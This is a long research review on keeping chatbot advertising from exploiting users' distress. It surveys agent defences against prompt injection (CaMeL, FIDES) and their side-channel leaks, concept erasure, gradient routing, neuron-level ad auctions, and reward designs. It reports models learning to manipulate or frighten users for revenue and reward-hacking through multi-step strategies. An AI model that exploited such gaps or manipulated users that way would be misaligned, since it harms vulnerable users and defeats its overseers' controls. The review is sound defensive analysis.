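Results for CaMeL depend heavily on the model and the setup. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists completion rates of 62.5% to 81.4% across the four areas with OpenAI's o4-mini, and one successful attack in 963. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL through an adapter, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and finished 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of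 banking tasks it could complete.

Later systems mostly try to complete more tasks or interrupt people less. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES by telling the planner the policies, so it can look for a plan that complies. With o3-mini, the paper's agent completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a human for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential step. *Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to the command line. In one set of tasks, it asked for approval 22.5 times less often per completed task than a lightly restricted agent, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower.

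These numbers apply only loosely to advertising. In the tests, FIDES hid untrusted data from the planner but not confidential data, so the results don't show how hiding confidential data would affect performance. These systems are also designed to stop outside attackers, such as a stranger sending a malicious email, on the assumption that the company configuring the agent is trustworthy. In advertising, that company has a motive to leak user data. A checker enforces whatever policy the provider writes, so an outsider would need to see both the policy and evidence that the checker is running.

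CaMeL's tracking also had a gap that a determined engineer could exploit. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. For a rich customer the variable never changes, so CaMeL never marks it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. They found a second gap in the code around the checker, which runs the program again after the checker blocks it. Whether the checker blocks an attempt reveals one bit of information about the secret, so repeated attempts can extract all of it.

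### Labels that spread too far

Labels accumulate because each new result inherits the labels of its inputs and nothing removes them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of teams of agents with persistent memory, in which an agent that had once seen sensitive data stayed labelled. Giving all the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the share of tool calls that ended up labelled sensitive, and so did splitting the work among more agents. But in the best-connected teams, the number of links to monitor grew with roughly the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread, so the paper concludes that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

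One way is to work out which inputs a reply used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this from a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. When tuned to miss about 1% of the inputs that had affected a reply, the tool correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of those that had not. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

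That is useful for an office agent, but I would not want an advertising barrier to rest on it.

A 1% miss rate lets through 10,000 of every million flows, and the rate holds only while new conversations resemble the ones used for tuning. Xu and colleagues also count an input as used only if the reply visibly reflects it or depends on it for something such as a decision or a format. If a user's fear made the reply slightly warmer towards a loan, that might not count as use.

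### Two stores for memory

A developer could use labels to divide a chatbot's memory into two stores. A *care store* would hold information the assistant needs to advise the user well and keep them safe, such as a lost job. A *commercial store* would hold information the user is willing to have used for shopping, such as a shoe size. The advertising and checkout systems could read only the commercial store.

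| Item | Care store | Commercial store |
|---|---|---|
| "Lost job in August" | Yes | No |
| Inference that the user is anxious | Yes | No |
| "Wants running shoes, size 9" | Yes | Yes, if the user agrees |
| "Show no advertisement now" | Yes | Yes, as one bit that the system then deletes |
| Sponsors' offers | No | Yes |

New memories should go into the care store by default. A model that has read the whole conversation can't safely decide which memories to release to commercial systems, because everything it writes, even a note about shoes, inherits the confidential label. Something other than the model has to authorise transfers, and the user is the obvious candidate.

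Kolluri and colleagues faced a similar choice and decided against letting their agent remove confidentiality labels wholesale, because whether private information should be released depends so much on the situation. Instead, they have a person approve individual actions. People can answer a question like "Give this shop your shoe size?", but if they were asked before every advertisement, they would soon click through without reading.

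The rule in the last row of the table protects the answer and requires a second kind of label, which marks sponsors' text as untrusted. ChatGPT's separate advertising system already provides something like this half of the barrier, but not the half that the care store would add.

A single "no advertisement" bit is harmless, but if the advertising system kept every one, after thirty conversations it would have a record of which nights the borrower was in distress. Training an advertising model on the care store can also undo the division. Under a strict reading of the rules, such a model inherits the store's label and must not be used to choose advertisements.

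There seems to be no published test of a chatbot with memory divided this way. The nearest evidence, a simulation by Gregory and colleagues, suggests that the division would help but would not be enough. A provider would also gain from coaxing users to move facts into the commercial store, so the wording of the request to move them would need as much scrutiny as the software.

### How much one advertisement can reveal

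Suppose the advertising system may only name one of 1,024 categories. Each choice can carry up to 10 bits of information about the user, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person from everyone alive, so four such choices could in principle identify the user.

A sensitive fact can often be conveyed in very few bits. If 2% of users are distressed, learning whether a particular user is one of them takes only 0.14 bits on average. A single yes or no is enough to convey this, and a 10-bit channel can carry much more. Limiting the size of a message can therefore stop someone from leaking a whole conversation, but not from revealing that the user is distressed.

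Permitted inputs can reveal secret information about users even when noninterference holds perfectly. The definition compares only users who send the same permitted input, so the advertisement can depend on that input in any way. A system that shows payday loan advertisements to everyone who asks about loans after midnight satisfies the definition because it never uses the label "anxious", though most of the people it reaches may be anxious. To prevent this, the provider would also have to label the hour and the topic as secret, which would leave it little information for choosing advertisements.

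### What a click tells the advertiser

The advertiser can also learn things that no system sent it. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, showed this on Facebook, which promised not to give advertisers personal information. She knew a friend's college and employer, which together matched only that friend. For a few cents, she ran five identical advertisements targeting those details, one for each age from 33 to 37. Facebook's reports showed that only the advertisement for age 35 had appeared to anyone, which revealed the age her friend had hidden from everyone.

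Facebook responded within a week by discouraging campaigns with an estimated audience below about 20 people. Korolova pointed out that an attacker could create 20 fake accounts to fill the audience. In 2018 Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that advertisers could still target a single person on Facebook without that person knowing.

Korolova's second attack uses clicks. An advertisement that offers confidential help with marital difficulties reveals something about anyone who clicks on it. She knew of no foolproof remedy, and requiring a large minimum audience doesn't prevent the attack, because each click still reveals something about the individual who made it.

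With a chatbot, the advertiser doesn't have to plan any of this. Suppose 1,000 people ask about loans, 200 of them anxious, and the advertising system has learned to show a lender's ad to 180 of the anxious people and 40 of the calm ones. If both groups click equally often, about 82% of the people who click will be anxious, compared with 20% of everyone who asked. The lender never requested anxious customers and receives only aggregate reports from the provider, but it gets the names of the people who click through to its website and apply.

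### Tool servers that carry advertisements

User data can also leave through the requests an agent sends to third-party servers when it looks up prices or bookings. *Ads for Agents* examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of 101,363 open servers, 579 (about 0.6%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements when queried. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not access servers that require a login.

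The advertisements depended on what the agent asked. Repeating a query returned nearly the same advertisements. Adding an intention to buy, while keeping the subject the same, cut the overlap by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as changing the subject did. Only 9.3% of the advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destinations.

The researchers did not measure how much personal information agents pass along, but they note that an agent fills in its request from the conversation. It could ask a loan-comparison server for "personal loan rates, Ohio", or for "urgent loan, unemployed, needs cash by Friday". A checker can stop the second request if the information about the lost job came from the care store, but not if the borrower typed everything into the current conversation and nobody labelled it. A safer design builds the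 request from a fixed form with fields such as amount and state, which leaves no room for other personal details.

### Ways to limit the leak

**On-device selection** would send a batch of advertisements to the user's phone, where software would choose one. The phone already displays the conversation, so the advertising system would not need to read it. Korolova cites two such proposals that use cryptography to count and bill for advertisements correctly. In 2011 she doubted that advertising companies would adopt them soon, because the companies would have to give up control of the matching and know less about each user. The phone would also have to download many advertisements that it never shows. The chatbot's servers would still process the conversation, so a provider that broke its promise could read it there.

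Broad categories reveal less about a user. Cutting 1,024 categories to eight reduces the most information that a choice of category can carry from 10 bits to three. However, what the categories cover matters more than how many there are. "Debt relief" alone reveals that the user is a borrower, while "personal finance" also covers people opening a savings account. Advertisements matched to broader categories fit users less well and earn less.

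*Differential privacy* adds randomness in a measured amount. Applied to the choice of advertisement, it requires that for any two states *s* and *s′* and any advertisement *a*,

P(a | s) ≤ e^ε × P(a | s′).

When *ε* is zero, this is noninterference. When *ε* is 1, seeing the advertisement can raise an observer's estimated odds that someone is distressed by a factor of at most 2.7, which would increase a probability of 2% to about 5%.

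Accuracy drops sharply when there are many categories. A standard method picks the best-fitting category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + N − 1), where *N* is the number of categories, and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. With *ε* at 1, it picks the best one 28% of the time when there are eight categories, but only 0.3% of the time when there are 1,024, which is hardly better than ignoring the user. The leaks also add up, so ten advertisements at that setting have a combined *ε* of 10, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of 22,000.

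Differential privacy is much more practical for the reports that advertisers receive. If each person counts at most once, setting *ε* to 0.1 typically changes a total by about 10. An advertiser whose campaign drew 50,000 clicks would not notice an error of that size, but it would have hidden the single viewer in Korolova's report.

None of the three hides what a click reveals when the system has chosen who sees an advertisement. The provider can make a click less revealing by showing the same advertisement to more calm people. In the loan example, the share of anxious people among those who click falls back to 20% only when 720 of the 800 calm people also see the lender's advertisement. At that point, anxious people are no more likely than calm ones to see it, so the provider is no longer targeting them.

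## Removing or confining knowledge of the user inside a model

Even if a provider blocks every outgoing flow of user data, its model can still infer the borrower's distress before writing the answer. The provider could instead change the model, by removing the inference from the model's internal numbers or confining it to a part that the provider can switch off.

### Directions and probes

A layer's activations form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If conversations with anxious users tend to lie in one region and those with calm users in another, the line from the calm average to the anxious average gives a *direction* for anxiety. In effect, the linear probes in the earlier dashboard study measured how far a conversation lay along such a direction.

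A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Changing the activations, as the dashboard team also did, tests whether the model uses it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applied both methods to three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Probes could predict users' attributes from a compressed "user vector" almost as well as from the full activations. A compact representation of the user is convenient both for erasing the information and for reading it.

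### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to erase an attribute with a guarantee. After the edit, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations and gives everyone the same probability. They proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same average activations, or equivalently when

Cov(X, Z) = 0,

where *X* is the activations and *Z* is the attribute, for example 1 for anxious and 0 for calm. Many edits would achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

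r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here *μ* is the overall average, *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling.

Suppose a model has only two activations and four users:

| User | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Anxious | (4, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Calm | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
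| Calm | (2, −1) | (3, −1) |

Before the edit, the anxious users average (4, 0) and the calm ones (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. The two numbers don't correlate, so the rescaling cancels out and LEACE replaces the first number with its overall average, 3. Both groups then average (3, 0), and a linear probe trained in the usual way will give everyone a 50% chance of being anxious.

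But the table still shows who is anxious. Squaring the second number gives 9 for both anxious users and 1 for both calm ones. Even a simple cut-off that labels users anxious if their second number is above 2 gets three of the four right. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the convex loss functions normally used to train probes, not raw accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar toy example in which a non-linear boundary separates the groups after LEACE.

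Belrose and colleagues tested the method by removing information about gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often it correctly predicted men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. If a provider erased information about users' distress and then kept training the rest of the model to increase revenue, the model might similarly learn to use that information again.

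### What linear erasure leaves behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about an attribute survives LEACE in four image models, using photographs of faces. The score is the chance that an attacker ranks a random photograph with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so an auditor who ran only the linear test would have approved an erasure that had barely worked.

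The layers of a language model are non-linear, so if LEACE edits only layer 10, layer 11 can do the equivalent of squaring the second number and infer the user's anxiety again. Layer 11 can also infer it from the user's words, which reach it through the activations for the rest of the conversation. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to every layer in order and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. This removes any linear signal that a layer rebuilds, but the layer may already have used the signal. The researchers also left open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the attribute non-linearly.

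Proxies are a problem even for a perfect eraser. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays that doctors might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess at the tube, with a score of

1/2 + |β|/2,

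where *β* is the difference between the two rates. Here that comes to about 0.89, without looking at the image at all.

They proved that when the attribute and the task are associated like this, any edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis must also destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis. In the X-ray test, LEACE cut a linear classifier's score for diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, and an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with a score of 0.771. A variant that erases only what the image adds to the diagnosis kept the classifier's score at 0.865 and left the tubes about as detectable.

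The loan example has the same structure. Suppose 70% of distressed users ask about loans and 10% of other users do. The topic alone then gives a score of 0.8 for spotting distress, and the model needs the topic to answer the question. Among people who ask about loans, an eraser could at most remove the additional information about distress that comes from the phrasing and the hour. This is a more modest but more realistic aim than removing all information about distress from the model.

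Newer erasure methods also try to prevent non-linear classifiers from recovering an attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes after earlier non-linear methods had been applied. Their method, Obliviator, reduces non-linear dependence step by step and tracks how much usefulness is lost at each step. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce a version of the activations that is independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the original activations from that version and the gender. With BERT, they reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. The better version of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at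 about 61% for the same level of erasure.

The theoretical guarantee behind the second method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when the two are entangled, no method can perfectly erase the attribute and perfectly preserve the rest. They are closely entangled in a message such as "I need money by Friday or I lose the flat", where the details needed to help the user also reveal the user's financial distress.

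### Removing user attributes from chat models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited open models that were screening job applicants. They found a direction *u* for race and another for gender by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's and rescaling the result. As the model ran, they moved each activation list *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

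v′ = v + (b − ⟨v, u⟩)u.

Setting the component to zero instead had badly damaged some models in preliminary tests.

Although every prompt told the models not to discriminate, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups once the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name and culture. The edit usually brought the difference below 1% and always below 2.5%. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students, so it can handle some proxies that remain in an anonymised résumé. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

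In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used a setting closer to ordinary conversation. Their simulated users never stated their race, gender or age but hinted at it, for example by using slang or mentioning a festival, and then asked for five films. The researchers removed the direction representing one attribute inside the model while it answered. In Qwen3-8B, this changed the recommendations up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points, even at the strongest setting.

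Removing one attribute without disturbing another was much harder. Films associated with the targeted attribute became significantly rarer in seven of 18 attempts, and the other attribute's share stayed the same in only three of those seven. In one Qwen3-8B test, race-related and age-related films declined together. An attempt to remove information about a user's distress could likewise remove information about urgency. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still read the attribute afterwards, so the information may have remained in the model, unused.

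Erasure can also backfire. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), removing the gender direction from a recommender made its output differ more between men and women.

These three studies covered race, gender and age, which stay the same throughout a conversation. Distress can appear halfway through a message and is harder to label, so the studies' methods would probably succeed less often on the inferences that matter most to a lender.

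### Gradient routing

Erasure works on a model that has already learned to recognise the attribute. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier, by controlling where in the network the learning takes place. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually 1 to let an adjustment through and 0 to block it. To remove knowledge, the developer adds spare neurons, lets examples of the unwanted knowledge adjust mainly those neurons, and deletes the neurons after training.

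The team first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed the knowledge better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. The team suggests *absorption* as the explanation. Once the spare neurons have learned from the labelled stories, they help to predict the unlabelled ones too, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, in proportion to how much data the team had routed.

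They then routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After deleting the region, they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and on two virology examples. Its prediction error was then 0.182 higher than before on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The larger increase on virology text is clear evidence of localisation, but some of the model's knowledge of viruses remained.

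Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which took 6% more computing. The model needed 92 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used similar masks to confine memorised text, but the model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers deleted anything. All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones.

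Knowledge of users would be harder to route than knowledge of virology, which has a recognisable vocabulary, because distress shows in ordinary words such as "by Friday". Absorption would help, because a developer wouldn't need to label every distressed message. But it might also draw in the model's general understanding of emotion, which the model needs to discuss a novel or write a letter of condolence.

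### What a blind model can't do

The main objection to removing or confining this knowledge is that the model needs it to help the user. If the provider had erased the model's ability to recognize distress, the borrower who asks about loans at one in the morning might get a comparison of lenders, when a better adviser would first ask about Friday's payment. A model that can't represent despair may miss a person who hints at suicide without using the word. A model that can't tell a teenager from an accountant will explain compound interest badly to one of them. Yan and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that removing a model's sense of a user's age could also stop it from choosing suitable films for a child.

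The small losses on MMLU are weak evidence of how much removing knowledge of the user would harm a model's help, because the exam's questions don't depend on who is asking. A model could keep its score and lose its ability to notice that a user is in crisis. An experiment with LEACE is better evidence of the risk. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69. Erasing a concept does little harm when the task doesn't need it, but good advice depends heavily on knowing about the user.

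Keeping a system from telling users apart doesn't reliably prevent exploitation either. In the earlier arithmetic, such a system sometimes did best by pitching to everyone.

### Two parts that write one answer

The provider could instead remove information about a user's distress only from what the sales part of the model reads, leaving the part that helps the user unchanged. If the sales part only fills a box below the answer, it is a separate advertising system with a better filter on its input, and this approach could work about as well as the filter does. Separation is much harder if both parts contribute to the same answer.

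In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers communicate through a shared set of activations called the *residual stream*. When the part that helps the user records there that the user is frightened, the sales part can read it. The provider would need an eraser at every point where the sales part reads the stream, and a linear eraser wouldn't be enough. The answer can also reveal what was erased, because a model writes one token at a time and rereads what it has written. Once the answer includes "since this week is so tight", the sales part can get the information from the text. To prevent this, the sales part would have to work without access to the answer so far, and its contribution would then be a separate advertisement again.

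The provider could reverse the order, so that the blind part picks a product from the topic alone and the part that helps the user writes the sentence about it. But the part writing the pitch would then have access to the inference that the user is anxious. Suppose the blind part puts the same lender in every answer about loans, and 2% of anxious users apply after a neutral sentence, compared with 6% after a soothing one. Training that rewards applications would favour the soothing sentence for anxious users, even though the part that chose the lender had no information about who was anxious.

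To stop this, the provider would have to keep the commercial reward from adjusting the part of the model that helps the user. Gradient routing could do that in principle, and Cloud and colleagues tested a toy version. They trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid, with labels showing which one it had reached only some of the time. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts when labels were available and to head for nearby ones when they weren't. With routing, each behaviour developed mostly in its own module, and the team could use the diamond module alone. With labels available 5% of the time, that module did about as well as other methods with labels available six times as often.

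The experiment suggests confining the model's sales behavior to a module instead of confining its knowledge of the user. A developer can label sales conversations far more easily than signs of distress, and could switch the module off whenever the user seemed vulnerable, leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact. But while the module was on, it would still read the shared activations. The researchers also warn that their method needs the remaining part of the model to behave coherently on its own, which is much easier to achieve on a grid than in a conversation.

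### Neuron Auctions

Access to a model's activations can also serve advertisers. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose selling influence over individual neurons. For each brand, they write fill-in-the-blank prompts to which the brand is the answer, and score how much each neuron raises the brand's probability. Subtracting the same neuron's scores for competing brands leaves the neurons most specific to this one. While the model writes its answer, the platform multiplies the activations of the brand's top *k* neurons:

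h′ = λh.

The team set *λ* to 2. The effect was weak at 1.5 or below, and at 3 the model often only repeated the brand's name.

Each advertiser chooses *k* from a menu of prices. A neural network sets the prices to maximise

revenue + w × q,

where *q* is the quality of the answer for the user and *w* is the weight the platform gives it. In tests with 100 pairs of advertisers on three open models, buying more neurons earned a brand more mentions, and a rival's purchases made much less difference. In one example, a user who has watched news of a humanitarian crisis asks where to donate. At a price of zero, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. At 0.372, with 200 neurons amplified, it gives more detail and a link to the website. At 0.4191, with 700, the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer.

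Raising *w* improved the answers and reduced the platform's earnings, so the design gives a platform a way to restrain itself. But *q* measures only an answer's relevance and coherence, as scored by another language model, so a fluent, relevant case for a payday loan would score well.

The auction operates inside a model that has probably inferred the user's state, though the auction doesn't use it. Because the method multiplies existing activations, a lender's neurons might get a bigger boost in a conversation where fear about money had already activated them. A platform able to double a neuron's activation could also run a probe for distress and charge lenders more when it found it. Similarly, the decoder that Simai and colleagues built to support erasure can set the attribute to any chosen value.

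Neuron Auctions leaves the user's prompt unchanged and inserts no advertising text, so an auditor who read the system prompt and searched the data flows for sponsored material would find nothing. To detect the sale, the auditor would need a record of every change the provider made to the model's activations.

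## Training objectives that do not reward exploiting the user's state

A provider can change what training rewards without changing what the model knows about its users, much as regulators stopped banks from paying analysts for helping to win deals. It is difficult to stop rewarding a model for exploiting a borrower's anxiety while still rewarding it for noticing that anxiety.

### Drawing the incentives

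Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, showed how to find a system's incentives from a drawing. A *causal influence diagram* has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for other relevant facts. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision marks something the system knows when it decides. For the person asking about loans, a simple diagram has these arrows:

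| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State before → Reply | The model reads signs of anxiety in the message |
| State before → State after | Anxious people tend to stay anxious |
| Reply → State after | A reply can frighten or calm the user |
| Reply → Revenue | A pitch can sell something or irritate |
| State after → Revenue | Anxious people are more likely to take the loan |

A *response incentive* exists when the best policy must vary with a fact. One can test for this by deleting every arrow into the decision that carries no information useful for earning the reward, then looking for a path from the fact to the decision. The arrow from "State before" to "Reply" remains because the user's state helps predict whether a pitch will sell.

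A *control incentive*, or a gain from changing a fact, is possible wherever a decision can affect the reward through that fact. Here, the reply affects the user's subsequent state, which affects revenue, so frightening the user may increase revenue.

The response test can detect proxies. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, so the predictor has a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. It has no response incentive on gender because gender doesn't help predict grades in this example. Dropping high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race.

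The tests show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and their results depend on the diagram's arrows being correct. A response incentive is not bad in itself, since rewarding good debt advice would also create one.

### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to remove a control incentive without withholding information from the system. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their example is political beliefs, and a borrower's fear seems to qualify. A *path-specific objective* rewards only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part.

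In ordinary training, action *a* earns R(a, Zₐ), where *Zₐ* is the delicate state that results from *a*. The path-specific version is

R(a, Z₀),

where *Z₀* is the delicate state that would have followed from some default action. The simplest choice is to assume that the state stays as it was.

In the earlier example, a sales pitch earns 3 from an anxious user and loses 1 with a calm one. An alarming pitch that dwells on late fees would make every calm user anxious and lose 0.5 in goodwill.

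| Reply | Calm user, ordinary reward | Calm user, path-specific | Anxious user, ordinary reward | Anxious user, path-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain pitch | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Alarming pitch | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the ordinary reward, the best policy frightens calm users and then sells to them. The path-specific reward scores an alarming pitch to a calm user as if the user had stayed calm, so the best policy leaves calm users alone. But it still pitches to anxious users, because they were already anxious before the model replied. If half the users are anxious, this policy earns an average of 1.5 per user, the same as targeting distressed users earned before.

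The path-specific reward removes one reason to keep people frightened. Under the ordinary reward, a model that calmed an anxious borrower before making its pitch would score lower because it would lose the sale. The path-specific reward would not lower the model's score for calming the borrower, but it would not give the model a reason to do so either.

Farquhar and colleagues' toy example has the same limit. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, while the path-specific agent goes the long way round. But if the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short way. The researchers mostly want this, since they want an agent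 that adapts to changes it did not seek. A lender's chatbot trained this way could likewise exploit the borrower's state at one in the morning, as long as it had not sought to bring that state about.

### A simulated recommender

The same team also tested path-specific objectives in a simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users came back more often when they liked what they saw, and the team assumed that they grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. An ordinary recommender gained by making tastes more predictable. The team treated tastes as delicate and tried three defaults for them: frozen at their starting point, drifting by a fixed rule, and developing as they would under random recommendations.

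All three slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive to change someone protects them only if they are *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour without that aim is unlikely to harm them. A frightened person reading about late fees at night may not be stable in this sense.

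The team also chose not to treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they assumed a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Loyalty therefore grew as it had before. A chatbot provider would face a harder choice, because a user who returns every night may be satisfied or dependent, and the two can look the same in the data.

A more basic obstacle is that scoring the alarming pitch properly requires knowing how a calm user would have responded to it without becoming alarmed, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot settle such questions for effects that extend beyond a single time step. The trainer then needs a simulator or extra assumptions, and simulated borrowers are much simpler than real ones.

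Everitt and colleagues suggest a practical approximation for recommenders, in which the designer rewards the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences instead of actual clicks. The predictor must not learn from people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered individually. A chatbot provider could predict purchases the same way, but a predictor that had information that the user was anxious would still give a sales pitch a high score.

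### Leaving revenue out of the reward

The direct way to remove the commercial response incentive is to leave purchases, renewals and time spent out of the reward. The model then gets no commercial reward for answering a user's anxiety with a sales pitch. It may still learn to respond to anxiety, but only where doing so improves something else the reward measures.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises the company's intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves some room for interpretation, since someone has to decide which extra time benefits the user. The commitment is still stronger than a ban on advertisers shaping answers, because it also covers subscription revenue.

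To check such a promise, an outsider would need to see every reward signal and how it is computed. Even if none of the signals measured revenue, training could still reward exploitation. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit gullible users from their ratings alone. If people rate replies that soothe them more highly, and soothed people renew their subscriptions, then training on ratings raises renewals even if no one made that a goal.

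### Penalising differences that only revenue explains

A provider that keeps revenue in the reward could add a penalty when the model treats calm and anxious users differently. The theory comes from Everitt and colleagues' work on *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision would stay the same if a sensitive attribute, such as race, were different. They prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. So a penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from treating people differently. They give proofs and worked examples but do not test such a penalty in an experiment.

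In the earlier arithmetic, with half the users distressed, targeting earned 1.5 per user and pitching to everyone earned 1. A penalty above 0.5 for unequal treatment would therefore make pitching to everyone the best policy. With only 2% of users distressed, a penalty above 0.06 would be enough to end targeting, and the best policy would be not to pitch at all. Depending on how many users are distressed, the same rule could protect them from the pitch or leave them exposed and extend it to everyone else.

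A blanket penalty would also punish good advice, since the borrower in trouble should get a different answer from someone comparing loans for a new kitchen. One way to separate the two is to let the user's benefit vary with their state while counting revenue only as an average over all users:

score = w(a, s) + average of r(a, s′) over all users' states s′.

Here *w* is the benefit to a user in state *s*, and *r* is revenue. Suppose a pitch to an anxious user brings in 3 units of revenue and does 2 units of harm, while a pitch to a calm user does no harm. The average revenue from a pitch is 1. With ordinary revenue, pitching to the anxious user scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the model pitches. With averaged revenue, it scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model does not pitch. Averaging therefore stops a pitch whenever its harm exceeds the average revenue, even if the revenue from that particular user would be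 much higher.

One drawback is that calm users would get a pitch that annoys them, because the average hides their annoyance. The method also needs an accurate measure of *w*, the thing a revenue-seeking provider is least likely to have. Without one, the model goes back to pitching to everyone.

### Approval for single steps

Exploitation may take several messages. A chatbot could ask a borrower what would happen if Friday's payment failed, let them describe it, and recommend a lender three replies later. If a sale follows, ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the opening question for it.

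*MONA* (2025) describes a way to break this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training treats each step separately and rewards it with

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's judgement of how much the step improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as useful beforehand. An opaque strategy that happens to pay off later earns nothing extra.

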